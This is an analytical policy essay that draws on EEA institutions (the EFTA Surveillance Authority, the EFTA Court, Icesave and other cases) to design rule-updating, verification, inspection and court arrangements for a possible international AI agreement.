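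The Act has also kept changing. Amendments took effect in the EU on 27 July 2026, and on 10 November the Commission added a regulation on sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing AI systems (Europalov's *KI-forordningen*). The EEA EFTA states will have to deal with such changes as well as the original text.

In the meantime, Norway's government published a draft national law in summer 2025, received nearly 150 responses and aimed for the law to take effect in late summer 2026. It now hopes to send a bill to the Storting in spring 2027, depending on the talks with the EU. *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government opened a consultation on the EU's July amendments on 30 October 2026. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the government has also set up KI Norge, a national centre that advises companies and is to run a sandbox,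 and is working on a separate AI safety strategy. Iceland will need its own legal measures to bring in the Act. Liechtenstein will not need them for the text itself but will still have to appoint an authority to enforce it.

Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to disclose deepfakes, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Because of the delay, none of this applies in Norway yet, although general laws on privacy, crime and copyright do. Norwegian companies must still follow the Act if their systems are for use in the EU, so the gap mainly affects people in Norway.

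The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Norway could be ready for these requirements if it keeps to its new timetable.

### Taking rules without a vote

Somauroo reports that critics in Reykjavik call the EEA arrangement "government by fax" because Iceland receives rules from Brussels without helping to make them. The EEA EFTA states have no votes in the Council and no seats in the European Parliament. Norway can negotiate over who will supervise developers under the AI Act, but it has no vote on which uses of AI the Act bans.

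Defenders answer that the EEA has brought Iceland prosperity, and that a country of about 390,000 people would have little weight in a union of some 449 million anyway. This explains why Iceland may benefit from taking EU rules, but it doesn't make the arrangement democratic. A better answer is that each parliament outside the EU keeps the right to refuse. No EU institution can impose the AI Act on Norway without the Storting's consent, whereas the parliament of an EU member state cannot refuse it.

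The value of the right to refuse a new act depends on the consequences of using it. The Norwegian government's *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (2026) says that more than 400,000 Norwegian jobs depend on the EEA Agreement and that two thirds of the country's exports go to the EU. Refusing a single act puts only the affected part of the agreement at risk, so these figures overstate the consequences, but they help explain why governments stall instead of refusing. Norway's parliament, the Storting, also votes at the end, on a text it cannot amend. Members have proposed that the government consult them much earlier, while the text can still change.

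Iceland's August referendum is weak evidence that voters consent to rule-taking, since a voter could dislike both EU membership and the EEA. The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, took the result as a sign that most voters are content with things as they are.

The objection would carry less weight against an AI agreement whose parties all had a vote on new rules, but it would apply in full if the United States and China wrote the rules and invited others to join. The EEA EFTA states at least get access to a large market in exchange for adopting rules they cannot vote on. Smaller parties to an AI agreement would probably want something comparable, perhaps access to advanced chips or to the strongest models.

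### Three ways to update an AI agreement

The parties could let a technical body update the rules, require consensus for every change, or let each state refuse a change but face consequences for doing so.

| Method | Speed | Consent | Risk that the pillars drift apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical body | Weeks or months | Given once, in advance | Low, unless national law lags behind |
| Consensus | Often years | Given for each rule | High if one side moves first, otherwise low |
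| Refusal at a price | Months, with a fixed date | Given for each rule, under some pressure | Confined to the rules that a state refuses |

The AI Act already uses the first method in part, since the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law from Parliament and the Council. An AI agreement could give a technical body similar power over the computing threshold for licensing. The treaty would have to limit that power to keep the parties' advance consent meaningful. For instance, it might let the body lower the threshold by up to half each year but not create a new duty.

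Without primacy, however, the body's new threshold would not override an old one in a national statute. Parliaments could avoid this by defining the threshold in their statutes as whatever number the body last published. Some constitutions may not allow a parliament to delegate even that much power, and those states would have to amend their rules each time, as Iceland and Norway do now.

Consensus best protects each state from rules it does not want. In the EEA it also causes the pillars' rules to diverge, but only because the EU applies its new rules without waiting for the other parties. If no party to an AI agreement could apply a new rule until all had agreed to it, the pillars would continue to have the same rules, though these might be outdated. Each state could also demand a concession in return for its consent.

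Under treaties Switzerland has negotiated with the EU, Swiss voters could still reject new EU law in the fields the treaties cover, but the EU could then respond with compensatory measures. Zurkinden, an expert who advised the Swiss parliament on an earlier draft, concedes in Mondaq's interview *Die neuen Verträge sind deutlich besser als der Rahmenvertrag* that this would no longer be direct democracy as the Swiss know it. He또 expects the EU to show restraint if the refusal comes from a referendum. In an AI agreement, such leniency would give governments a reason to put unwelcome rules to a popular vote, so the parties should agree on the consequences of refusal beforehand and make them the same whoever refuses.

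A price also works better for some rules than for others. A state that refuses to relax a limit on training mainly harms its own developers, but one that refuses to tighten a limit can train models that the others have given up, and they may then stop complying too. A rich state might gladly pay to train those models.

The method should therefore depend on the rule. A technical body is well suited to setting limits on training, because these go out of date quickly and one state's refusal could undo them. New duties for companies, such as reporting incidents with models that they use only internally, could take effect on a fixed date for every state except those that refuse and accept the consequences. Because consensus is slow, the parties should reserve it for changes to the agreement's basic terms, such as giving inspectors access to military laboratories.

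## Setting up the surveillance body

Once the parties have adopted a rule, somebody has to check that they follow it. In the EEA EFTA states, the EFTA Surveillance Authority does this. It had 90 staff at the end of 2025 and, under the *Agreement on the European Economic Area*, follows procedures similar to the EU's. It mostly compares national laws and practices with the common rules. An AI agreement would also need inspectors who can find out what a data centre is doing, which is harder than comparing laws and practices with rules.

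### Who appoints the Authority and who pays for it

A College of three members leads the Authority and decides by majority. Its rules are in the *Surveillance and Court Agreement*, the treaty between the three states, which the EFTA Court publishes online. In practice each state nominates one member, and all three governments must agree on every appointment. Because two votes are enough, Norway's nominee cannot block a case against Norway.

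Members of the EFTA Surveillance Authority may not take instructions from any government, and the governments promise not to try to influence them. Only the EFTA Court can dismiss a member, and only if the Authority asks it to.

Reappointment is the weaker point. Terms last four years and are renewable, so members who want a second term need the consent of every government, including any they have taken to court. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), two of the three members who served in 2025 stayed on when a new term began in January 2026. Nothing suggests that either of them treated a government leniently, but an AI agreement could remove the temptation by giving members a single, longer term.

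The governments also set the Authority's budget each year by unanimous agreement, so any one of them can block an increase. They have to consult the Authority before they change its proposal. The budget for 2025 was about €23 million. Norway contributed 89% of the states' share, Iceland 9% and Liechtenstein 2%. Norway therefore pays about €20 million a year to a body whose job includes taking it to court. The three states paid 8% more than in 2024, so they do not appear to be deliberately underfunding the Authority.

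All staff work on temporary or fixed-term contracts, and 53 of the 90 are nationals of the three states. Turnover brings in people with recent experience. It may also make some officials reluctant to annoy a ministry at home that could be their next employer.

### From a complaint to the court

*EEA Law Enforcement* (Joséphidès and Einarsson, 2025), a presentation by officials of the Authority and the EFTA Court, lists four ways the Authority's investigations start. States must report on how they carry out certain rules. Officials compare national laws with the EEA text in what they call a conformity assessment. People and companies can complain. The Authority can also open a case on its own initiative, as it did in 2025 after reports that Norway was not treating its waste water properly. The treaty lets the Authority demand all necessary information from governments and companies.

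In a few fields the Authority carries out its own inspections. It made three security inspections at ports and airports in 2025, and it regularly audits food safety and animal welfare in Iceland and Norway. These visits can uncover problems that a review of the law would miss. One series of audits found that neither country checked the bakeries and breweries that sell their leftovers as animal feed. States can take years to fix the problems that auditors find. Of 98 recommendations that the Authority made to Iceland after audits between 2018 and 2022, 28 were still open when it published its 2025 update.

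If the Authority suspects a breach, it often sends the state a preliminary view first. The formal infringement procedure then has three steps:

1. The Authority sends a letter of formal notice, which explains why it thinks the state is in breach and invites a reply.
2. If the reply does not settle the matter, the Authority delivers a reasoned opinion and sets a deadline for compliance.
3. If the state misses the deadline, the Authority may ask the EFTA Court to declare a breach.

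The word "may" leaves the Authority free to stop before the third step. The treaty sets no deadline for the Authority itself. A complainant probably cannot force it to pursue a state, because individuals can sue over inaction only when the Authority has failed to address a decision to them. The Authority can lose in court, as it did in 2013 over Iceland's failed Icesave savings accounts.

### The record in 2025

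The Authority's open cases about states that were late in putting EEA rules into national law fell from 138 to 124 during 2025. Its other main group of internal market cases, which covers complaints, conformity assessments and rules that a state has applied wrongly, grew from 199 to 228 because the Authority opened 102 cases and closed 73. Complaints from the public more than doubled, to 66.

Sixty of the 73 closed cases ended without formal proceedings. The EFTA Surveillance Authority attributes this to dialogue with the states and says fewer than 2% of cases reach the EFTA Court. That is encouraging, but some cases close because the Authority finds no breach, as with a complaint about Norwegian procurement law that it closed in April.

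Its list of court proceedings contains five new infringement cases from 2025, all over rules on website accessibility or cybersecurity that Iceland or Norway had failed to put into national law.

The annual report gives no average length for a case, but some of its examples have dates:

- In October 2023 the EFTA Court found that Liechtenstein's limits on foreign lawyers in legal aid cases broke EEA law. The Authority opened a case the next month and sent its first formal letter in April 2025, 17 months later, although the court had already settled the legal question.
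- The Authority took Norway to court in July 2024 over its limits on who may own large stakes in banks and insurers. The judgment came in September 2025, after 14 months.
- New rules on workers whom employers post abroad took effect in January 2023, and Norway soon confirmed that it had fully implemented them. The Authority concluded that it had not, and sent a formal letter in October 2025.

These examples suggest that a disputed case takes two to four years from first suspicion to judgment. A few take far longer, such as the Authority's case against Iceland over the rank of EEA rules in national law. That pace is tolerable for legal aid, but some large AI training runs would finish before the first letter arrived.

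The third example also shows a weakness in the best-known measure of compliance. Twice a year the Authority publishes each state's transposition deficit, the share of EEA rules that the state has not reported as implemented on time. Its target is 0.5%. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Internal Market Scoreboard (No 58)* (2026) gives these figures for the end of May 2026:

| State | Deficit, directives | Deficit, regulations | Average delay, directives |
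|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1.3% | 0.7% | 16.8 months |
| Liechtenstein | 0.6% | Does not apply | 16.2 months |
| Norway | 0.7% | 0.7% | 23.4 months |

Regulations become law in Liechtenstein automatically, so it has no deficit for them. The three states' average deficit for directives is 0.9%, slightly lower than the EU average of 1.1% that the European Commission reports. The scoreboard measures lateness well, but it is a poor measure of compliance because a state that reports a rule as implemented lowers its deficit even if its law is inadequate, as Norway's was on posted workers. The scoreboard also leaves out rules that are still waiting for the Joint Committee.

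### Stronger powers over companies

In competition cases, the Authority can do much more than send letters. It can search a company's offices without warning, fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or close a case by making the company's own promises binding. Protocol 4 to the Surveillance and Court Agreement sets out the procedure (International Competition Network, 2018), and Article 110 makes the fines enforceable.

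The Authority fined Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, €112 million, about five times what the Authority spent in 2025. Companies have two months to challenge a decision before the EFTA Court, which can also change the amount of a fine. Two Icelandic pharmacy groups have challenged the Authority's decisions to raid them. A lawsuit does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so a company gains little by suing just to delay it.

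The Authority can also act against companies indirectly, through governments. If a government gives a company an unlawful subsidy, the Authority can order the government to recover the money. In 2025 it ordered Norway to do this after the municipality of Lørenskog failed to collect the full price of land it had sold to a developer. An AI agreement could give its surveillance body the same power over a government that quietly pays for a company's forbidden training run.

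Even with these powers, some cases are slow. In March 2024 the Authority objected to an exclusive right that a Norwegian regulator had given to the power exchange Nord Pool. It accepted Norway's promise to end the arrangement in December 2025, 21 months later.

### An EU agency drafts and the Authority decides

The EU's direct power over companies, which is now delaying the AI Act in the EEA, was also a problem in finance. Three EU agencies, the European Supervisory Authorities, oversee banking, insurance and securities markets. They can give orders to national regulators and, in some cases, to firms.

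Finance ministers from both sides agreed on a compromise in October 2014. The EU agency drafts a decision, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts it for firms and regulators in the three states. To allow this, the states added a protocol on financial supervision to their own treaty. A Norwegian government bill contains the protocol's text.

The most recent version dates from 2026. The EU gave its financial agencies further powers in December 2019, and the EEA took more than six years to follow. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/735* (2026) contains the draft, and the EEA Joint Committee (2026) adopted the decision on 20 March as No 88/2026.

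Suppose a Norwegian company that reports share trades to regulators is hiding errors in its data. Under the draft, if the company falls under EU-level supervision, the Authority consults the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency for securities markets, and appoints an investigator who has played no part in supervising the company. The Authority can demand documents and inspect the company's offices. ESMA's staff may help, and have a right to take part in investigations if ESMA asks. If an inspection needs a judge's permission, the judge may check that the order is authentic and proportionate, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary or demand to see the file.

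The Authority passes its findings to ESMA without undue delay. ESMA hears the company and drafts a decision, such as a fine. The Authority then adopts the decision, basing it only on findings the company has been able to comment on. If the financial system faces serious and imminent damage, both bodies can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company can appeal only to the EFTA Court. The three states decide what happens to the fine, but the Authority gives ESMA the fees it charges for supervision.

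The same decision sets deadlines for dealing with a national regulator that neglects its duties. The EU's banking agency first recommends what the regulator should do, and the regulator has ten working days to reply. If the regulator has not complied within a month, the Authority may issue a formal opinion, again based on an EU draft. Any opinion must come within three months of the recommendation, or four if the Authority extends the period. The ordinary infringement procedure has no such timetable. However, the deadlines in the financial procedure start only after the agency has finished investigating, so the difference between the two is somewhat smaller than it appears.

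The Authority's final decision is arguably a formality, but it gives the company a right of appeal to the EFTA Court instead of an EU court. The Authority investigates, but the EU agency hears the company and writes the text, so the Authority has little to add at the end except its signature. This method has become routine in energy. In 2025 the Authority adopted 13 decisions on Norway's energy market, mainly on the rules for the electricity grid and electricity trading. It bases such decisions on drafts from the EU's energy agency. The annual report does not show how often the Authority changed a draft.

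An AI agreement could borrow this method. A joint technical institute would examine a model or a training run and draft a decision, and each side's surveillance body would adopt it for the companies under its control. No company would take orders from a foreign body, and everyone would work from the same facts. However, a surveillance body might delay adopting a draft, and the Authority's duty to act "without undue delay" is too vague for a training run that may last only a few months. The parties could instead provide that an urgent draft takes effect after, say, three days unless the surveillance body rejects it and publishes its reasons.

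### What AI inspectors would have to check

Most of the Authority's work starts from something visible, such as a statute or a refusal at a customs office, but a company that trains a forbidden model leaves few public traces. Checking that a party keeps its promises under an AI agreement is called verification, and researchers have studied technical and institutional ways of doing it in some detail.

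*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, to confirm that a party's statements about its use of AI chips are true and to confirm that it is not using other chips in secret. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers similar methods and assumes that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. The table combines the two papers' assessments.

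| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether any leave | Usable at once | Needs access to the site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches of almost any rule | Usable with little preparation | Depends on who knows and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false reports | Already in use for other treaties | Hard for third parties to check |
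| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips with better security | A stolen key lets a chip fake its location |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs more research | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all use | Needs more research | Needs a computing cluster that all sides trust |
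| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Some versions are common | Not yet safe from a determined state |

The methods that rely on people are ready, but most of those that need new technology are not. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the approaches they studied would need years of research. One exception may be a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test one in less than two years, assuming someone pays for it.

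Giving inspectors access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre and count the chips does not need the chips to report their own location. Both papers therefore leave governments with an uncomfortable choice between letting foreign inspectors in to verify some rules soon and waiting for devices that reveal less.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow the chips from the factory. Data centres are harder to watch because developers could spread one large training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

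Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all sites, because each site could look acceptable on its own. In an example with invented numbers, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month (10,000 × 720). If inspectors can confirm how 95% of those hours were used, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 5 million chip-hours would take almost 14 months using that site's unexplained hours, but fourteen such sites could finish it in a month.

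One way around this is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, which moves little data in or out, but they could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

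Inspectors who test a model before its release also need to know that it is the one the company will release. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed mode that keeps the company's model secret from the testers and the testers' questions secret from the company. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips could withstand an attack by a government. They also warn that the science of testing is young, so inspectors might examine the right model and still miss its dangers.

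Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because a government could choose loyal staff and tell few of them what it is doing. The second view seems safer for countries where an informant risks prison. Anyone in the EEA can complain about a government without much fear, but an AI agreement could not count on that everywhere.

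No single method has to be perfect if several work independently. Three independent methods that each had a 40% chance of exposing a breach would together have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). In the earlier model of delay, with a response after six months, that increase raises the largest tolerable monthly gain from 0.6 to 2.8 times the later monthly loss. But methods often fail together. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

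### Choosing the design

A single inspectorate would treat everyone alike and need only one set of experts, who are scarce, but the United States and China would each have to admit inspectors who answer partly to the other. Two separate bodies would be easier for both countries to accept, but their findings would be much less credible because each body would inspect its own side. The EEA can rely on two bodies, the EFTA Surveillance Authority and the European Commission, because its members are not military rivals and the two bodies constantly exchange information.

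It may be better to separate finding facts from taking decisions. Mixed teams from both sides could inspect data centres and record what they find, much as ESMA's staff can join the Authority's investigations. Each side's own body would then decide what its companies must do. This would not work for military laboratories unless the parties accepted foreign inspectors there too, and they may well refuse.

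Reports are a reasonable start for monitoring a duty to pass and enforce national laws. Inspectors should still check a sample of them, because Norway's mistaken report on posted workers went without a formal challenge for more than two and a half years. For limits on training, reports are useful mainly as claims for inspectors to test.

The agreement should also settle what happens when a state refuses to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear agreements others can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. Inspectors would then not need to prove what is inside the site to establish a breach.

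Advance notice is another easy way to get information. EEA states must notify the Authority of certain draft rules before adopting them, and the Authority can veto some measures by telecoms regulators. An AI agreement could likewise require governments to announce any exemption from licensing before it takes effect. But a warning without a veto may achieve little. In 2024 the Authority raised concerns about a Norwegian bill on seafarers' wages, and in 2025 it opened a case about the resulting law.

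**Power over states or over companies.** The EEA's experience is a reason to give the body power over companies. The Authority can search and fine Telenor, but it can only write to Norway and then go to court. The largest AI developers are companies with offices, bank accounts and customers in many countries, so fines and inspections can reach them. A fine imposed after a training run would be too late, so the body would also need the power to order a temporary halt. Financial supervision already allows interim decisions in an emergency.

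Power over companies does not extend to armies or government laboratories, so the agreement would have to bind states themselves. It would also need limits on its inspectors. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose trade secrets and concentrate power, especially if the devices that monitor chips can also switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

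### Signs that the body depends on those it watches

A surveillance body can keep its formal independence while governments or companies control what it needs to do its work.

The first test of a surveillance body is where its cases come from. If nearly all of them begin with states' own reports, the body learns little beyond what governments choose to tell it. It is also a bad sign if the host state chooses which buildings inspectors visit, or if visits require weeks of notice.

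Staff shortages can be just as damaging. In 2025 the Authority spent about €0.5 million less on staff than it had planned, largely because of the timing of recruitment. One such year is harmless, but leaving inspectors' posts empty for years would do damage. An AI body would find recruitment particularly hard because most of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies it would inspect. It could offer salaries close to what those companies pay and bar inspectors from cases involving a recent employer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which works for a single country, already costs roughly $80 million a year, so a budget like the Authority's would not pay for much.

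The surveillance body would be vulnerable if any one party could block its budget. To prevent this, the parties could fix contributions for several years by a formula, such as each country's share of the world's AI chips. They could also charge developers fees, as financial supervisors do. Fees would make the body less dependent on governments but more dependent on companies, so no company should be able to negotiate its own fee.

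Case statistics can reveal favouritism but are easy to misread. At the end of 2025, Norway accounted for 54% of the Authority's open cases on complaints, conformity and wrong application, but only 31% of those that had reached the formal stage. Iceland accounted for 31% of the open cases and 61% of those at the formal stage. This could mean that the Authority is gentler with Norway, which pays most of its budget. It could also mean that Norway's larger civil service settles more cases early, or that more of the complaints against Norway are weak. Three of the five new court cases in 2025 were against Norway, which is evidence against favouritism. An AI body should publish the same figures for every party, along with its reasons for dropping cases, so that outsiders can judge whether it treats parties equally.

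## Setting up the court and limiting its powers

The EFTA Court decides whether a government has broken EEA law when the government and the EFTA Surveillance Authority disagree. The Court has considerable power over the Authority and companies, but it can do little more to states than declare what the law requires.

### What the court can and cannot do

Under the Surveillance and Court Agreement, the EFTA Court can declare that a state has failed to meet an obligation. The EFTA Surveillance Authority normally brings these cases, but one EFTA state can also sue another. The losing state must take "the necessary measures" to comply, and it chooses those measures itself.

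The court also keeps the Authority within the law. A state or a company can ask the court to declare a decision void on the grounds that the Authority lacked the power to make it, skipped an essential step, broke the law or misused its powers. If the Authority fails to act where the law requires it to, a state can call on it to act, wait two months for a response and then sue.

The court can order whatever interim measures are necessary in any case before it. For AI, this could be its most useful power, because judges could order a halt to a training run while they decide whether it is lawful. They would still depend on the state to carry out the order.

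Under Article 34, a national court that is unsure what an EEA rule means can, but need not, ask the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion. A government may limit this right to courts whose decisions nobody can appeal. The national court still decides the case, and the opinion does not formally bind it. In one such opinion, in September 2026, the EFTA Court concluded that EEA law prevents tax authorities from demanding information about a lawyer's clients beyond what is strictly necessary. Iceland's bar association welcomed that conclusion (Davíðsdóttir, 2026, *Lögmenn fagna niðurstöðu EFTA-dómstólsins*).

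The court cannot annul a national law or fine a state. The Authority has taken Iceland to court for failing to give EEA rules priority over other statutes (Kjartansson, 2026, *Í mál gegn Íslandi fyrir vanefndir á bókun 35*). If the Authority wins, the judges can declare the breach, but only Iceland's parliament can pass the law needed to fix it.

The EU's Court of Justice can go further. If a member state ignores a judgment, the Commission can ask the court to impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, because it had not complied with a 2020 judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. An AI agreement would have no such funds unless its parties paid deposits when they joined. Penalties can also be slow, even in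 the EU, where Hungary's came three and a half years after the first judgment.

### Icesave

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, offered online savings accounts called Icesave in Britain and the Netherlands. On 6 October 2008 the websites stopped working, and the bank collapsed the next day. Iceland moved its domestic customers' deposits to a new bank, but the British and Dutch customers had to rely on Iceland's deposit guarantee fund. Under an EU directive that is part of the EEA Agreement, the fund was supposed to cover at least €20,000 per depositor. It missed its final deadline in October 2009. By then the British and Dutch authorities had compensated most of the savers themselves.

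The Authority asked the court to declare that Iceland had broken the directive and the EEA Agreement's ban on discrimination by nationality. It mainly argued that the directive required a result, so the state had to make sure savers received their money if the fund could not pay. The European Commission intervened on the Authority's side and suggested that Iceland could have charged the surviving banks, let the fund borrow or, as a last resort, used public money. Britain and the Netherlands also argued that Iceland was responsible, while Norway and Liechtenstein argued against automatic state responsibility. Iceland replied that the directive obliged it to set up and supervise a scheme, and that no scheme could have survived the failure of almost all the country's banks.

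The court dismissed the whole case on 28 January 2013. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) explains that states had to create a guarantee scheme, supervise it, require it to cover €20,000 per depositor and let savers sue it. They did not have to pay depositors themselves if the scheme ran out of money in a crisis of that size.

The judges found support in a 2009 amendment to the directive, which replaced a rule that guarantee schemes "shall stipulate" a level of cover with one that member states "shall ensure" it. The change suggested that the old duty was narrower, although the court left open whether even the new wording would apply to such a large crisis. The judges also reasoned that banks were meant to bear the cost, and that a state guarantee could distort competition and encourage banks to take risks. They quoted the Commission's own 2010 impact assessment, according to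 which the directive did not legally require government rescues.

The discrimination claims failed for narrower reasons. The domestic deposits had moved to the new bank before the directive's protection applied, so the guarantee fund had not treated domestic and foreign depositors differently. The Authority had also chosen not to argue that Iceland should have moved the foreign deposits too. It asked only for the €20,000 minimum, which would not have made the two groups equal. According to the EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013), the judges had to decide the case within the limits the Authority had set.

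The same problem could arise in an AI agreement. If a treaty obliges a state to require licences for large training runs, the state may have complied even if a company trains a forbidden model without one. Parties that want to hold the state responsible for the outcome should require it to ensure that no unlicensed run takes place, and should decide whether a state that did its best is excused.

The Icesave case took 32 months from the formal notice to the judgment, and the court took a little over 13 of them. Iceland took 11 months to answer the notice because the Authority extended the deadline three times. Limiting extensions might therefore save nearly as much time as speeding up the court.

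### What the Authority's defeat shows

The defeat is good evidence that the court is independent of the Authority. The judges rejected all three of the Authority's claims, ordered it to pay Iceland's costs and disagreed with the Commission, whose goodwill matters to the EEA EFTA states. A government that has seen the Authority lose a major case has more reason to accept losing one itself later.

The Icesave ruling is much weaker evidence that the court is independent of governments, because a government won. A court that wanted to please the states that appoint its judges could have reached the same result. Rulings against governments, such as the October 2023 judgment on legal aid in Liechtenstein and the September 2025 judgment on bank ownership in Norway, are a better test. One of the three judges in Icesave was Icelandic, and the court does not publish individual votes, so outsiders cannot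 know whether that judge's presence affected the outcome. In an AI agreement, a judge from the accused state should probably step aside.

### Following the EU's judges

The EFTA Court has some discretion because it need only pay "due account" to newer EU rulings. It presumes that identically worded provisions mean the same thing in both pillars, but it can depart from that presumption. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2021) quotes the presumption from an earlier case against Norway in a decision about judicial appointments.

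In Icesave, the EFTA Court did not clearly depart from EU case law, because no EU judgment had decided whether a state must pay when a whole banking system fails. The Authority and the Commission relied on an EU judgment about negligent bank supervision in Germany, but the Court found that it concerned a different question.

The EFTA Court departed more clearly from the EU's Court of Justice in *Jabbi*, a 2016 case about a Norwegian who had lived in Spain and wanted to return home with her Gambian husband. The Court of Justice had held that a spouse's right to live in the citizen's home country came from EU citizenship, not from the directive on free movement. The EEA Agreement has no equivalent of EU citizenship, so the EFTA Court drew the right from the directive by analogy. It read the same text differently so that families in both pillars would have similar rights.

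This kind of flexibility works because the two courts agree on most things and one of them leads. If the United States and China each had a court for its own pillar, neither would accept the other's lead. One court might count several linked runs as a single training run while the other counted them separately, and developers under the second could stay below the limit by splitting their work. A joint body would need final authority to interpret the shared rules.

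### Who appoints the judges

The three governments appoint the judges by unanimous agreement for renewable six-year terms. Renewable terms create the same risk for judges as for members of the Authority. In *Attack on the EFTA Court's Integrity*, the court's former president, Baudenbacher (2019), writes that a foreign government temporarily blocked his second reappointment.

The clearest test came on 1 December 2016, when the governments reappointed the Norwegian judge Per Christiansen for only three years, with no possibility of renewal. Three days later, seven Norwegian academics complained to the Authority that this broke the treaty. On 20 December a Liechtenstein appeal court asked the EFTA Court whether that court's bench would still be lawful once Christiansen's old term ended, according to the EFTA Court's *Judge Per Christiansen re-appointed for a second six-year term of office* (2017).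 The Authority asked all three governments to explain the decision. On 13 January 2017 they repealed it and gave Christiansen the full six years. A month later the EFTA Court ruled that its bench was lawful.

The safeguard worked within six weeks, largely because the treaty sets judges' terms at an exact number of years. If it had set only a "reasonable" term, the academics would have had a harder case to make. The governments also backed down before the court had to decide whether they had broken the treaty. If they had refused, the judges would have had to rule on whether their own court was lawfully composed, with no higher court to review the decision.

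A seven-member panel of former EU judges, members of national supreme courts and other lawyers gives a non-binding opinion on whether each candidate for the EU's courts is suitable. The EFTA Court has no such panel. In 2021 people complained about this, but the EFTA Surveillance Authority closed the case because the EEA treaties do not require one. It added that unanimous appointment is itself a check on quality. That argument is only partly convincing, because governments may approve one another's candidates to avoid objections to their own.

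Baudenbacher argues for a panel in *Remarkable findings on the EFTA Court*, an article on the Norwegian legal news site Rett24. He says that Norway opposed the idea and that three of its four judges until then had spent decades in the civil service. None had come from Norway's courts or private practice. Norway departed from that pattern in 2023 by choosing Michael Reiertsen, who had been an appeal court judge, to replace Christiansen (EFTA Court, 2024).

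### Fosen-Linjen and the change of bench

The EFTA Court has only three judges, so replacing one can change the law. Baudenbacher believes this happened in the Fosen-Linjen cases. Fosen-Linjen, a Norwegian ferry company, sought compensation for lost profit after a public body broke the rules in a tender. On 31 October 2017 the court advised that a simple breach of procurement law could be enough to make the public body liable.

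Two weeks later Baudenbacher, who had been president during the case, announced his resignation. The Norwegian appeal court declined to follow the opinion, and Norway's Supreme Court then asked the EFTA Court about the issue again. By then Baudenbacher had left, and Páll Hreinsson, whom a substitute had replaced at the first hearing, was president. In August 2019 the EFTA Court advised that not every breach is enough in itself to justify compensation for lost profit.

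In Rett24's *EEA is Norway shooting itself in the foot*, Baudenbacher calls such second requests "judicial revisionism", made in the hope that new judges would answer differently. He is defending his own ruling, and the law was less settled than he suggests. The first opinion was under two years old, and a 2010 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice had left the conditions for compensation largely to national law. The second opinion arguably brought the EFTA Court closer to the EU's position.

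Baudenbacher makes the same complaint about *Jabbi*, where Norway's Supreme Court also asked again, but in 2020 the new judges kept the earlier interpretation. The change of judges gave the losing side a reason to seek a different ruling, but it did not automatically change the law.

A larger bench would reduce the temptation, but only moderately. Suppose a legal question is so evenly balanced that each judge is equally likely to vote either way. A three-judge court then has a 75% chance of splitting 2–1. If a randomly chosen judge later leaves, the chance that this judge was in the majority is 2/3, and the chance that the replacement votes the other way is 1/2. The chance that the ruling flips is therefore 0.75 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25%. With five judges it is about 19%, and with nine about 14%. The EFTA Court asked in 2011 to be able to sit with five judges in important cases, which would have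 helped a little. Requiring the court to give strong reasons for abandoning a recent decision might help more.

### How one country stopped the WTO's appeal court

Governments can also disable a court by refusing to appoint judges. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between states, had seven members. Three of them heard each appeal, and every WTO member had to accept each appointment.

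In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, citing rulings that the member had joined. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments. It complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations that states had never accepted, treated its own past rulings as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, which left the body with too few members to hear new appeals.

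A state that loses before a WTO panel can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. In 2020 the EU, China and others agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join.

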